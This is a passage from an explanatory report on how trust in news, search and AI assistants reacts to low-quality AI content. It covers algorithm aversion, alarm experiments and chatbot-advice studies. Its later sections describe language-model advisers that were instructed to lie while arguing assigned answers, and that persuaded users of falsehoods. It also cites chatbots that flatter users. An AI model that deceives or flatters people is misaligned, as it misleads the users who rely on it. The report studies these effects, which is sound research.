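# How public trust in news, search and AI assistants reacts to low-quality AI-generated content

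## Trust, reliance and the ways people can react to a degraded source

An information intermediary is an organisation or system through which people receive information that others produced. Newspapers, search engines, social platforms, online marketplaces and question-and-answer forums are all intermediaries, and AI assistants now are too. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60% of US adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. People use intermediaries because they cannot check most things for themselves, which leaves them exposed when the quality of the information declines. Generative AI can cause such a decline because it lets anyone fill a website, shop or feed with fluent text and pictures at almost no cost, and some of that material ends up in channels that people had good reason to trust.

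People can react in at least four ways when a source gets worse. They might lower their trust by about as much as the source has declined, lower it much further and start to disbelieve good material, fail to notice the decline, or stop using the source. Finding out which of these happens requires care with the word "trust", because it covers several things that researchers measure in different ways and that do not always rise and fall together.

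### AI slop, and how much AI text there is

Critics use the term "AI slop" for AI-generated content made in quantity with little care for quality or truth. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how ordinary people understand the term, opens with a video, viewed 186.5 million times, about a doomed love affair between cats, one of which has human fingers. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) list three features of typical slop: it has little substance beneath a surface competence that would once have taken real skill, it takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and it can be mass-produced. They describe these features as a family resemblance rather than a strict definition. A strict definition may not be possible, because people perceive some human writing as slop and don't perceive all AI writing that way, as Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues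 (2025) note in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*.

Kommers and colleagues also object to treating slop as mere pollution, because it supplies niche content that nobody would otherwise have found worth producing. That seems right for content like the cat videos, which don't misinform viewers about cats. Similar material becomes a problem when it arrives through a channel that people use to find out what is true.

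Slop can't be counted directly, so researchers count AI-written text instead, usually in Common Crawl, a public archive of roughly monthly snapshots of the open web. The broadest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covers 5.1 million pages in many languages. It estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. A Pew study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found significant signs of AI authorship in only 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, puts the AI-written share of newly published English-language articles at about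 50%, flat since early 2025.

The 50% and the 24% are compatible, because one is a share of new articles and the other a share of everything online, old pages included. The gap between 24% and 10% is harder to explain. Both teams drew on the same archive and used the same detector, a program called Open Pangram that picks up statistical habits of AI prose. Restricting the sample to English ought to have pushed Pew's figure *up*, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. The main difference seems to be that Pew reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages, left out very short pages and used a statistical model to correct for wrong flags and missed pages alike. So 24% is probably the better estimate, though it leans more heavily on a model's assumptions. (Pew also found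 AI authorship in over a third of the pages that went up after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But only 10% to 15% of sampled pages carry a publication date, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, so that figure rests on a small and perhaps unusual group.)

None of these numbers measures what people see. When Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many important sites link to them, AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central tier and 27.5% in the least central, which includes dog-walking services and roofing contractors. They also cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 American newspaper articles, which found AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local outlets. Graphite, which has a commercial interest because it advises companies on search visibility, reports that AI-written articles mostly don't appear in Google and ChatGPT. An intermediary that filters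 well can stay good while the web gets worse. AI-written pages are also not necessarily wrong.

### Three things that "trust" can mean

*Trust*, in the narrow sense, is a person's belief that a source will be right. Researchers usually measure it by asking people. *Reliance* is acting on what a source supplies. Researchers measure it from behaviour, such as whether a participant changes an answer after receiving advice, whether a visitor stops at the summary or opens the link behind it, or whether a subscriber renews. *Trustworthiness* is how often the source is actually right. Measuring it requires someone who knows the truth, either a fact-checker who works through a sample or an experimenter who set the error rate.

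These can part company. A driver may think poorly of a navigation app and follow it anyway, because planning the route by hand is a nuisance. Something similar turned up when Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024), in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, ran two online experiments with 2,735 participants in the United States. Each participant rated the accuracy of a set of headlines, and the false share of the set ranged from 17% to 83%. Those who saw more false headlines trusted the news less. Yet their accuracy ratings of the headlines did not change, and neither did their ability to tell true from false, although they became more overconfident about it. A researcher who had only the trust question would have reported damage, and one who had only the ratings would have reported none. (Rating a headline is not yet acting on it, but it is a step nearer to reliance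 than a general question about "the news" is.)

How much people should rely on a source depends on the harm an error would do and the effort of checking, as well as on how trustworthy the source is. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) define calibrated reliance as choosing the action with the lowest expected cost given the evidence, such as accepting a partner's work, checking it or taking over the job. They wrote the definition to test language models, but it also applies to people. A source that is nearly always right may still need checking when an error would be disastrous, and checking a poor source is wasted effort if the result could not change the decision.

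### Four reactions, and the data that would show each

Suppose a news site used to be right in 95 articles out of 100, but is right in only 85 once its owners start filling it with AI text. If readers lower their expectations from 95 to 85, they have recalibrated. If they lower them to 60, that is over-distrust, and they will reject articles worth believing. If they still expect 95, or keep acting on the articles as before, they have under-reacted. Some readers may stop visiting the site, which is abandonment.

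To show recalibration, a researcher must measure both trust and trustworthiness, before and after the source degrades, on comparable scales. For example, a drop from 4.1 to 3.6 on a five-point trust scale cannot be compared with a ten-point rise in errors. Yearly surveys of trust in news measure only trust, so a fall could reflect recalibration, over-distrust or a composition effect, where the average moves because people have a different mix of sources in mind even though their trust in each one is unchanged. Experimenters can avoid this problem by fixing the share of false items themselves and looking at judgments item by item.

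Under-reaction is easier to demonstrate than abandonment, because a researcher can raise a source's error rate and measure whether reliance changes. Abandonment is visible in traffic, posts and subscriptions, but those counts don't show why people left, and some people leave a good source because another is more convenient. To attribute a departure to distrust, a researcher would have to ask the people who left, or find a case where the source's quality changed while the alternatives stayed the same.

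There is some evidence that people can recalibrate. In the experiments behind *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, participants viewed news feeds made up mainly of true or mainly of false headlines. They made more and faster errors on whichever type was rarer in their feed, and fewer errors on the common type. This is consistent with people forming an expectation of how much of the feed is true and relying on it for quick judgments. The expectation also persisted somewhat, which would make readers slow to lose trust in a source that gets worse and slow to regain it if the source improves. This result seems to conflict with Altay and colleagues' finding that participants' headline ratings did not shift with the share of false headlines. The first study's focus on fast, intuitive responses may explain the difference, but that is a guess.

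Participants in the mostly false feed responded sensibly, but they misjudged more of the true headlines as a result. Rejecting some good material therefore does not by itself prove over-distrust. It also matters how much good material readers reject and what they gain in exchange.

### Discernment and its blind spot

The usual measure is discernment, the share of true items a person accepts minus the share of false items they accept. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend it in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* over the once common practice of showing participants only false items, because that design cannot distinguish someone who is good at spotting false news from someone who believes no news at all.

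By this measure, people do fairly well. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap. Participants were also somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (by 0.32 standard deviations), which Pfänder and Altay call scepticism bias. However, most of the false news came from fact-checking sites and may have been easy to spot. In three American studies that took recent headlines directly from news outlets, people were worse at telling true news from false and erred towards belief.

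However, discernment, the gap between the shares of true and false items a reader accepts, can stay the same while the reader accepts less of everything. Suppose a reader sees 100 items, 20 of them false, and at first accepts 90% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. If a scare about fake content lowers both rates by 20 percentage points, discernment stays at 50 points, but the reader rejects 16 more true items and 4 more false ones.

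| | Before the scare | After the scare |
|---|---|---|
| True items accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| False items accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Discernment | 50 points | 50 points |
| Right judgments out of 100 | 84 | 72 |

After the scare, the reader believes half as many falsehoods, so a study that measured only false items would make the scare look like a success. But the reader also rejects 24 true items instead of 8 and gets 12 fewer judgments right overall, while discernment is unchanged. Someone who believed every item without reading it would get 80 right, which is more than this fairly careful reader now gets. This is why Guay and colleagues want researchers to report the effects on true and false items separately, as well as the difference between them.

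Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments under uncertainty, has terms for what happened. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* distinguishes low truth sensitivity, where a person cannot tell true from false, from a low acceptance threshold, where a person lets too much through. The scare mostly raised the threshold. (Not *only* the threshold. In the standard bell-curve version of the theory the reader's sensitivity slips a little, from about 1.53 to 1.37, so the theory and the simple subtraction do not quite agree on what counts as "no change".)

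When does a raised threshold pay? Let *f* be the share of items that are false, and suppose that acceptance of true and false items falls by the same amount, *d*. For each item that comes along, the reader can expect to gain *d* × *f* right judgments, from falsehoods newly rejected, and to lose *d* × (1 − *f*), from truths newly rejected. The net change is

*d* × *f* − *d* × (1 − *f*) = *d* × (2*f* − 1),

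which is positive only if *f* is more than one half. The size of the scare affects how much the reader wins or loses, but not which of the two it is. In the example the formula gives 0.2 × (0.4 − 1) = −0.12, the 12 judgments in 100 that went missing.

That calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If believing a falsehood is *k* times as bad as rejecting a truth, blanket suspicion does more good than harm when *k* × *f* is greater than 1 − *f*. This means *k* has to exceed 4 when 20% of items are false, and 19 when 5% are. Suspicion works much better when it falls mostly on the false items. With 20% false items, if the scare had cut the reader's acceptance of true items by only 5 points, and of false items by 20 as before, the good and harm would have been equal at *k* = 1.

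Five per cent is not an arbitrary choice. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, reviewed measurements of online news diets in the United States and Europe and took 5% as a reasonable figure for the share from unreliable sources. They then simulated a population that accepts 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. Driving the 30% down to zero improved the overall score about as much as raising the 60% by a single point. (Direct arithmetic on their parameters gives about 1.6 points, which does not alter the moral.)

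Acerbi and colleagues doubt that a high *k* could justify suspicion. They argue that for every harmful falsehood there could be a true item that counters it, and that accepting the true item would do as much good as accepting the falsehood does harm. They add that much misinformation seems to have minimal effects. The first argument requires the correction to exist and to reach the same reader, which is a lot to assume for, say, a wrong drug dose, where a *k* above 19 is plausible. The 5% figure also predates ChatGPT, and it describes whole news diets rather than any particular shop, forum or search page. The calculation therefore has to use the *f* and *k* of the case at hand. Guay and colleagues ask researchers to commit to their weighting before they run the experiment.

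### Judging by cues

All of this assumes that the user of an intermediary knows *f*, which is generally not the case. Learning it from experience requires ground-truth feedback, meaning that people see the correct answer after making a decision. Readers of news or search summaries seldom get such feedback, and a wrong date looks just like a right one. Even with perfect feedback, a modest decline is hard to detect. A reader who already knew the old error rate exactly would have to check roughly 150 items to detect a rise from 5% to 10% by the usual statistical standards.

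So people rely on cues. Pfänder and Altay mention the source's name, fonts, hyperlinks, picture quality, advertisements and tone. These cues are imperfect but useful. In the United States and Europe, people's trust in particular outlets correlates strongly with fact-checkers' ratings of them. Polish was also informative when it took effort and most careless publishers did not bother with it. The superficial competence that Kommers and colleagues describe makes polish less informative, because an AI-written memo has good grammar whatever else is wrong with it. Readers who judge by polish will tend to under-react when quality falls, because the text is as polished as before.

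Other readers have picked up new cues. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes appear about twice as often on the web as in 2023, and that the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" has nearly tripled. People commonly write this way too, so neither cue proves that AI wrote a particular page. Readers who take a dash as a sign of AI, and AI as a sign of falsehood, are making two unreliable inferences and will reject some careful human writing along with low-quality AI content. With a truthful label, they no longer have to guess whether AI made something, but they may still assume it is false. People tend to rate the same content lower once they learn that AI made it (the disclosure penalty).

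## How people treat automated aids after seeing them make mistakes

Psychologists and engineers have long studied a simple case of a degraded source, in which a person learns that a machine giving them advice is sometimes wrong. The researchers mostly had cockpits and control rooms in mind, but the same questions apply to news sites and search pages: how far trust falls after a visible error, whether it can recover, and whether people also lose trust in things that work well.

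### Losing trust in an aid, and restoring it

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted it, even when it was reliable.

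The one exception was that students who learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more. An explanation seems to repair trust, or at least protect it. But it had this effect even when the trust was unwarranted, so an explanation that corrects excessive distrust of a good aid could also make people react too little to a bad aid's mistakes. To improve people's judgment, an explanation would have to help them predict which answers are wrong. Knowing only that all software makes mistakes lets people excuse any error without helping them spot the next one, whereas knowing that a translation program struggles with idioms helps them choose which sentences to check.

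### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on this question, and its title gave the effect its name. In the first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They saw real applicants' test scores, interview ratings and other details, and predicted how well each applicant had later done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model built from the same kind of data also made predictions.

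Three of the four groups of participants first went through a practice stage with 15 applicants, which the control group skipped. One group made predictions and saw how far off they were, another saw only the model's predictions next to the true results, and the third did both. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

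Choosing the model was worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for people's own predictions. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The same thing happened when 410 people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and again when 1,036 people did so in a direct replication. Humans made nearly twice as much error as the model on this task. The pattern also held when 354 people chose between the model and a stranger's predictions, so attachment to one's own judgment cannot be the whole cause. Across all the studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better. Even they chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in the smaller airline study that difference could have been due to chance.

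Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among participants who had seen only the model's performance. Participants' confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own performance, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the four studies that tested both effects, seeing the model perform lowered confidence in the model every time, while seeing the human perform significantly lowered confidence in the human only once.

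Participants who had watched the model perform expected less of it but still overestimated its accuracy, which makes it harder to call their reaction over-distrust. In the first study, the control group thought the model would come within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while those who had watched it said 28%. Judging from the bonuses, the real figure was about 18%. In the larger airline study, people who had seen nothing expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, and people who had watched it expected about 15. It ranked 6 perfectly.

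The costly mistake lay in the comparison. People who had watched only the model thought their own predictions would come close enough 33% of the time, when the real figure was about 14%. They had corrected some of their optimism about the machine and kept nearly all of their optimism about themselves. Those who had watched both forecasters ranked them correctly on average (37% for the model, 32% for themselves), but across the studies people who had seen the model perform still mostly bet on the human. (Participants in the first study gave these estimates after placing their bets, so some may have been justifying a choice already made.)

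This matters for news and search because people can be right to trust a source less and still end up using a worse one. For example, a reader who finds mistakes in a newspaper may switch to a less reliable source because they haven't seen its mistakes.

The aversion also seems to depend on how much control people have. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

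### Algorithm appreciation, and how the two findings fit together

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found something that looks like the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise the estimate. The measure was the weight a person put on the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

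In three experiments by Logg and colleagues, people relied more on advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm than when it was labeled as coming from other people. Everyone in an experiment got the same advice, and only the label differed. When 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, they moved on average 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The figures were 37% and 21% for forecasts of song rankings, and 38% and 26% for predictions of whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to prefer human advice.

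People preferred the algorithm's advice but still relied on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm was labelled as drawing on the estimates of 314 people, while the human adviser was one person picked at random. Participants should have given the algorithm's advice nearly full weight, but they gave it about a third.

The main difference between the two sets of experiments is that Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups had not either, and they either preferred the model or were about evenly split. In one experiment, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without a practice stage. When participants chose between the algorithm and another person, 88% picked the algorithm, compared with 66% when they chose between it and themselves. So people start out favourable to algorithms, more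 so when the alternative is someone else's judgement rather than their own, and seeing errors weakens that preference. Dzindolet and colleagues' students showed the same pattern.

Expertise matters too. Logg and colleagues compared 301 ordinary participants with 70 people who worked in American national security, using forecasts about business and world politics as well as the photograph. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and with the algorithm's advice available, they forecast less accurately than the amateurs. How researchers measure reliance may also matter. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to hand the whole decision to the algorithm, which is a bigger commitment than adjusting an estimate part of the way towards its answer.

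However, in an older experiment by Dijkstra, cited by Logg and colleagues, people continued to prefer the advice of a computer "expert system" after seeing it err. Seeing a machine make mistakes therefore does not always make people averse to it, and Dietvorst and colleagues themselves expect that people would keep using a machine that outperformed humans by a large enough margin.

In a recent study of chatbots, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that reliance on AI advisers started high and fell only with evidence of inaccuracy. They also found that a good track record made more difference to an AI adviser than to a human one, which suggests a revision of the 2015 account. People may react more strongly to a machine's record than to a person's, whether the record is good or bad. If so, "aversion" is their reaction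 to a disappointing record.

### False alarms and misses

In research on alarms, the kind of error also matters. A warning system can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss), and its user has a habit to adjust for each. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define *compliance* as the tendency to perform the action an alert calls for, and *reliance* as the tendency to refrain from acting when there is no alert. This sense of reliance is narrower than the ordinary one, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name.

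In principle, people should judge an automated aid's warnings separately from its silence. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast but has never missed a fire, its owner should doubt the alarm but sleep soundly when it is quiet. If it often misses fires but never gives a false alarm, the owner should get out when it sounds and check the kitchen even when it doesn't.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report published as a journal article the following year, tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that happened in half of the 80 trials. One group worked without help, and the other three heard alerts from an automated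 voice. The first of these three had an aid that made no errors, the second had one that caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, and the third had one that gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The two faulty aids were thus equally inaccurate, and the experimenters told participants which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
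| Alarms that were correct | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Silent trials that were correct | – | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Seconds to respond to a failure, when the aid had caught it | 0.91 (no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Sensitivity in telling failures from normal readings | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The students whose aid missed failures responded sensibly. They reacted to its alarms as fast as the group with the perfect aid and watched the gauge more closely when it was silent, which made their joystick work somewhat worse. The students with false alarms took about four times as long as the perfect-aid group to respond to a correct alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first, which was also sensible. But they also did badly with the joystick while the aid was silent, when they had no reason to look at the gauge, and they would have done better with no aid.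 Their tracking error before any alarm or failure was 243, compared with 182 for the group with misses and no more than 131 for the other two groups.

In this experiment, false alarms damaged both compliance and reliance on silence, while misses damaged only reliance on silence. The evidence is limited because each group had only about eight people. The gap between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that false alarms hurt the joystick task more than misses did. Dixon and colleagues also caution that their data cannot rule out a single kind of trust that false alarms lower more than misses do. Several earlier experiments had pointed the same way, though with weak statistics.

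Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The sound of so many alarms may be distracting, although they measured tracking before the alarm in each trial. People may watch the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster, but these students were slower. The most plausible reason seems to be that users notice a false alarm immediately but may notice a miss late or never, so false alarms do more to create a general impression that the aid doesn't work.

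### One bad gauge among good ones

Most sources combine parts that can differ in reliability. If one part is unreliable, a user could lower trust in that part alone, which researchers call component-specific trust, or in everything around it too, which they call system-wide trust.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people fly a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges, each with an automated aid. The two aids differed in reliability. Participants did not judge them separately, and seem to have combined their experience of both into a single impression of the whole system's reliability.

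A faulty aid is half the system when there are only two gauges, so later experiments added more. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance, but their agreement with the aids still followed a largely system-wide pattern. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* (Winter, Rice and Reid) describes two further experiments. In one, participants had accurate, detailed information about each of four aids and still treated them as a group. In the other, a single faulty aid among eight was enough to produce the effect, which was stronger when that aid gave false alarms than when it missed failures. This difference fits the idea that conspicuous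 errors reduce trust the most.

Pooling makes people underrate good gauges and overrate bad ones. Suppose one gauge in eight is right 70% of the time and the other seven are always right, so the average is about 96%. Someone who applies that average to every gauge underrates each good one by 4 points and overrates the bad one by 26. In the terms used for news readers, this person slightly over-distrusts the good material and badly under-reacts to the bad material. With only one good gauge and one bad one, both errors would be 15 points. If people do no more than average, a small amount of bad material in a large, good source should therefore do little harm to trust in any one good item.

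When one device makes a mistake, people may also lose trust in others. Winter and colleagues asked 98 people from European countries to imagine a flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot announced that there was no emergency. People who read this version trusted the masks less, but also the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screen. In most cases, trust in these other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks. Winter and colleagues consider this somewhat illogical, since the devices work independently, but passengers might reasonably wonder whether an airline that neglects its masks also neglects its landing gear. The study is also limited because the flight was imaginary and participants only gave ratings.

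Experience may make people more selective about which aids they trust. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which an unreliable drone did not significantly reduce experienced pilots' trust in the reliable drones in the same group. The pilots knew this kind of equipment, while most of the earlier participants were students who were new to theirs. But expertise does not always help, since the security professionals studied by Logg and colleagues ignored good advice.

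### From gauges to feeds and results pages

A panel of gauges with one faulty aid is the closest laboratory equivalent of a feed or a page of search results with some bad items in it. In both, good and bad information appear together, and the user can judge either the individual item or the whole display. False alarms and misses also have counterparts in search. A false article that a search engine ranks highly resembles a false alarm, because it draws attention it doesn't deserve. A good article that AI-written pages have pushed out of sight resembles a miss. If the alarm results carry over, conspicuous junk would make people doubt the good results they see and also wonder what the page has left out. The disappearance of good articles would reduce trust in the search engine less, because few people would notice it.

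The main reason to be careful about applying these experiments to readers is that participants received feedback that readers seldom get. Dixon and colleagues flashed the screen green or red after every trial, and Dietvorst and colleagues showed the true result after every practice prediction. The experiments therefore show only how people react to errors they have noticed. They give little reason to expect people to distrust AI-written errors that pass for ordinary text. Jones and colleagues found that people learned to tell good AI advisers from bad ones only when they received feedback.

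The error rates were also very high. Dixon and colleagues' faulty aids made 32 mistakes in 40 minutes, a rate of 40%, whereas Acerbi and colleagues estimated that unreliable sources make up 5% of a typical news diet. People might well turn against aids with lower error rates, since Dzindolet and colleagues' students turned against reliable ones, but the size of the effect in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

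The experiments also differ from news and search in how much one bad item indicates about the rest. The experimenters made their gauges independent, so it was a mistake to judge them as a group. Articles in a newspaper share editors and owners, so one fabricated story is evidence about the others. Search results fall somewhere in between, because different people wrote the pages but the same ranking system selected them. A reader who trusts a whole newspaper less after one AI-written story may be right to do so, even though the same response to a gauge would be an error.

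Readers also have a cue that the students lacked, because an article usually carries the name of an outlet, while a gauge looks the same whether or not its aid is reliable. This should make it easier for readers to decide how much to trust each search result separately than it was for the students to do so with each gauge's aid.

Pak and Rovira (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, warn that findings about automation may not transfer to consumer technology, since automation used to be used mainly by highly trained people in fields such as aviation. The warning applies less to these experiments because most of the participants were students or online volunteers with no such training, who resemble ordinary readers more than pilots do. Their situation was less ordinary, though, because Dixon and colleagues' students could ignore the voice but couldn't turn it off or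 replace it, while a person who is tired of a search engine can use something else.

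## Whether people notice an AI assistant that is always wrong

In the older experiments on automated aids, participants usually found out within seconds whether the aid had been right, but people who ask a chatbot a question often never find out. Jones and colleagues tested how much this feedback matters in four preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis plans published in advance. Participants talked to an AI assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and only some of them learned the correct answers afterwards.

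### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Each question had two possible answers, and participants rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. The level falls, because the rock displaces its weight in water while it is in the canoe but only its volume once it sinks. When Jones and colleagues tested the questions on students, 19% got this one right.

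Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, GPT-5 in the fourth) told to argue for an assigned answer and to lie if that helped. The assistant built a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the correct answer in all of them, in two or in none. In the fifth conversation, the test, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

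Jones and colleagues measured two outcomes. Persuasion succeeded if the participant ended up choosing the adviser's answer. The other outcome, change of confidence, also captures partial movement:

change of confidence = (confidence in the adviser's answer afterwards − confidence in it before) ÷ 2,

where confidence in the opposite answer counts as negative. Someone who starts out 20% sure that the water rises and ends up 70% sure that it falls has moved (70 + 20) ÷ 2 = 45 points.

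Some people would change their answers even without the adviser's influence, since someone who is guessing may guess differently the second time. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − *c*) ÷ 2, where *c* is the person's initial confidence as a fraction. The chance is one half for someone who is purely guessing and zero for someone who is certain.

### What feedback changed

The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the right answer after every conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have either a conversation or a "static hint", a single line that gave the assistant's answer with no argument. Experiment 4 used 386 adults recruited online to compare AI advisers with human ones, and all the decision-makers got feedback. The table shows how many people chose the adviser's answer in the final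 trial, depending on the adviser's record in the first four.

| | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: AI, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: AI, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: AI, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: AI, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 3: hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| Experiment 3: hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
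| Experiment 4: AI, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4: human, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded a larger share of people than the one that had always been right (48% against 38%), but those two groups had only 97 people in total, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With feedback, 67% followed the assistant with the perfect record and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Changes in confidence showed the same pattern. Experiment 3 is better evidence than the first two experiments, because the first two took place at different times and may have drawn different kinds of students.

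The percentages are lower in Experiment 3 because participants were harder to sway on its final question. Experiments 1 and 2 ended with a question on which participants had little confidence (just over 20% on average), so about 40% would have switched by chance. Experiment 3 ended with the question that each participant had answered most confidently and correctly, so only about 3% would have switched by chance, and the assistant was always wrong in that final conversation. The 67% who followed the "helpful" assistant gave up a right answer for a wrong one. They had learned from feedback how good the assistant had been so far, but this didn't help them spot its first mistake.

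Even with feedback, people learned less than they could have. In Experiment 1, after the assistant had been confirmed wrong four times out of four, 61% of participants still adopted its answer to a question they were unsure about. They rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the assistant that was always right, so they had noticed its record but seem to have trusted their own guess even less.

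Feedback also opened up a gap between good and bad hints (25% against 6%), and on the main measure this gap was not reliably smaller than the one for conversations. So people probably didn't need to build rapport with the assistant to learn whether its answers tended to be right. Conversation made the assistant more persuasive overall, regardless of its track record.

### Doubting an answer without doubting the assistant

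Participants without feedback noticed some of the falsehoods. In the earlier conversations of Experiment 3, which covered questions they felt sure about, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that being right made an AI adviser about 17 percentage points more persuasive when the participant began 90% confident, but only about 1 point more when the participant began 50% confident. People who think they know the answer can often resist a bad argument, but those who don't are about as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth.

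But people who resisted particular falsehoods did not become more sceptical of the assistant that produced them. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports a similar pattern among novices who solved problems with chatbots that flattered them to different degrees. Many users noticed differences in the chatbots' responses but attributed them to how they had phrased their own questions, which gave them no reason to trust a chatbot less after a bad answer.

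When an information source gets worse, readers can catch several errors and still lower their trust too little, because they may not count those errors against the source.

### High trust from the start, and the comparison with humans

Participants relied heavily on the assistant from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until it had proved itself. In Experiment 4, participants sided with the AI adviser in 83% of the first conversations in which the two disagreed, before the adviser had any track record. The figure was 90% after four correct answers, a rise that could be chance, but it fell to 55% for assistants that had been right half the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in these systems rather than gain it.

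That is mostly right, but a good record did increase trust where trust had room to rise. In Experiment 3, 67% of people who learned from feedback that their assistant was always right gave up a firmly held answer for the assistant's, compared with 38% of those who had an equally good assistant but got no feedback. The comparison in Experiment 4 was also flawed, because about 80% of the claims in the first conversation were true but only half of the final ones were. In a fairer but unplanned comparison, the figure for AI advisers rose from 74% to 90%.

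People relied more on AI advisers than on human ones. Across all the conversations in Experiment 4, including those where the adviser agreed with them, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was an AI and 65% of the time when it was a human. They were not told which kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those with an AI guessed correctly.

The human advisers, however, were other participants rather than experts, and the experimenters told them to defend an answer whether or not they believed it. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One wrote, for example, that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer a fluent chatbot to a stranger doing their best, but it provides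 little evidence about whether they would prefer it to a doctor or a good newspaper.

### How far the results apply

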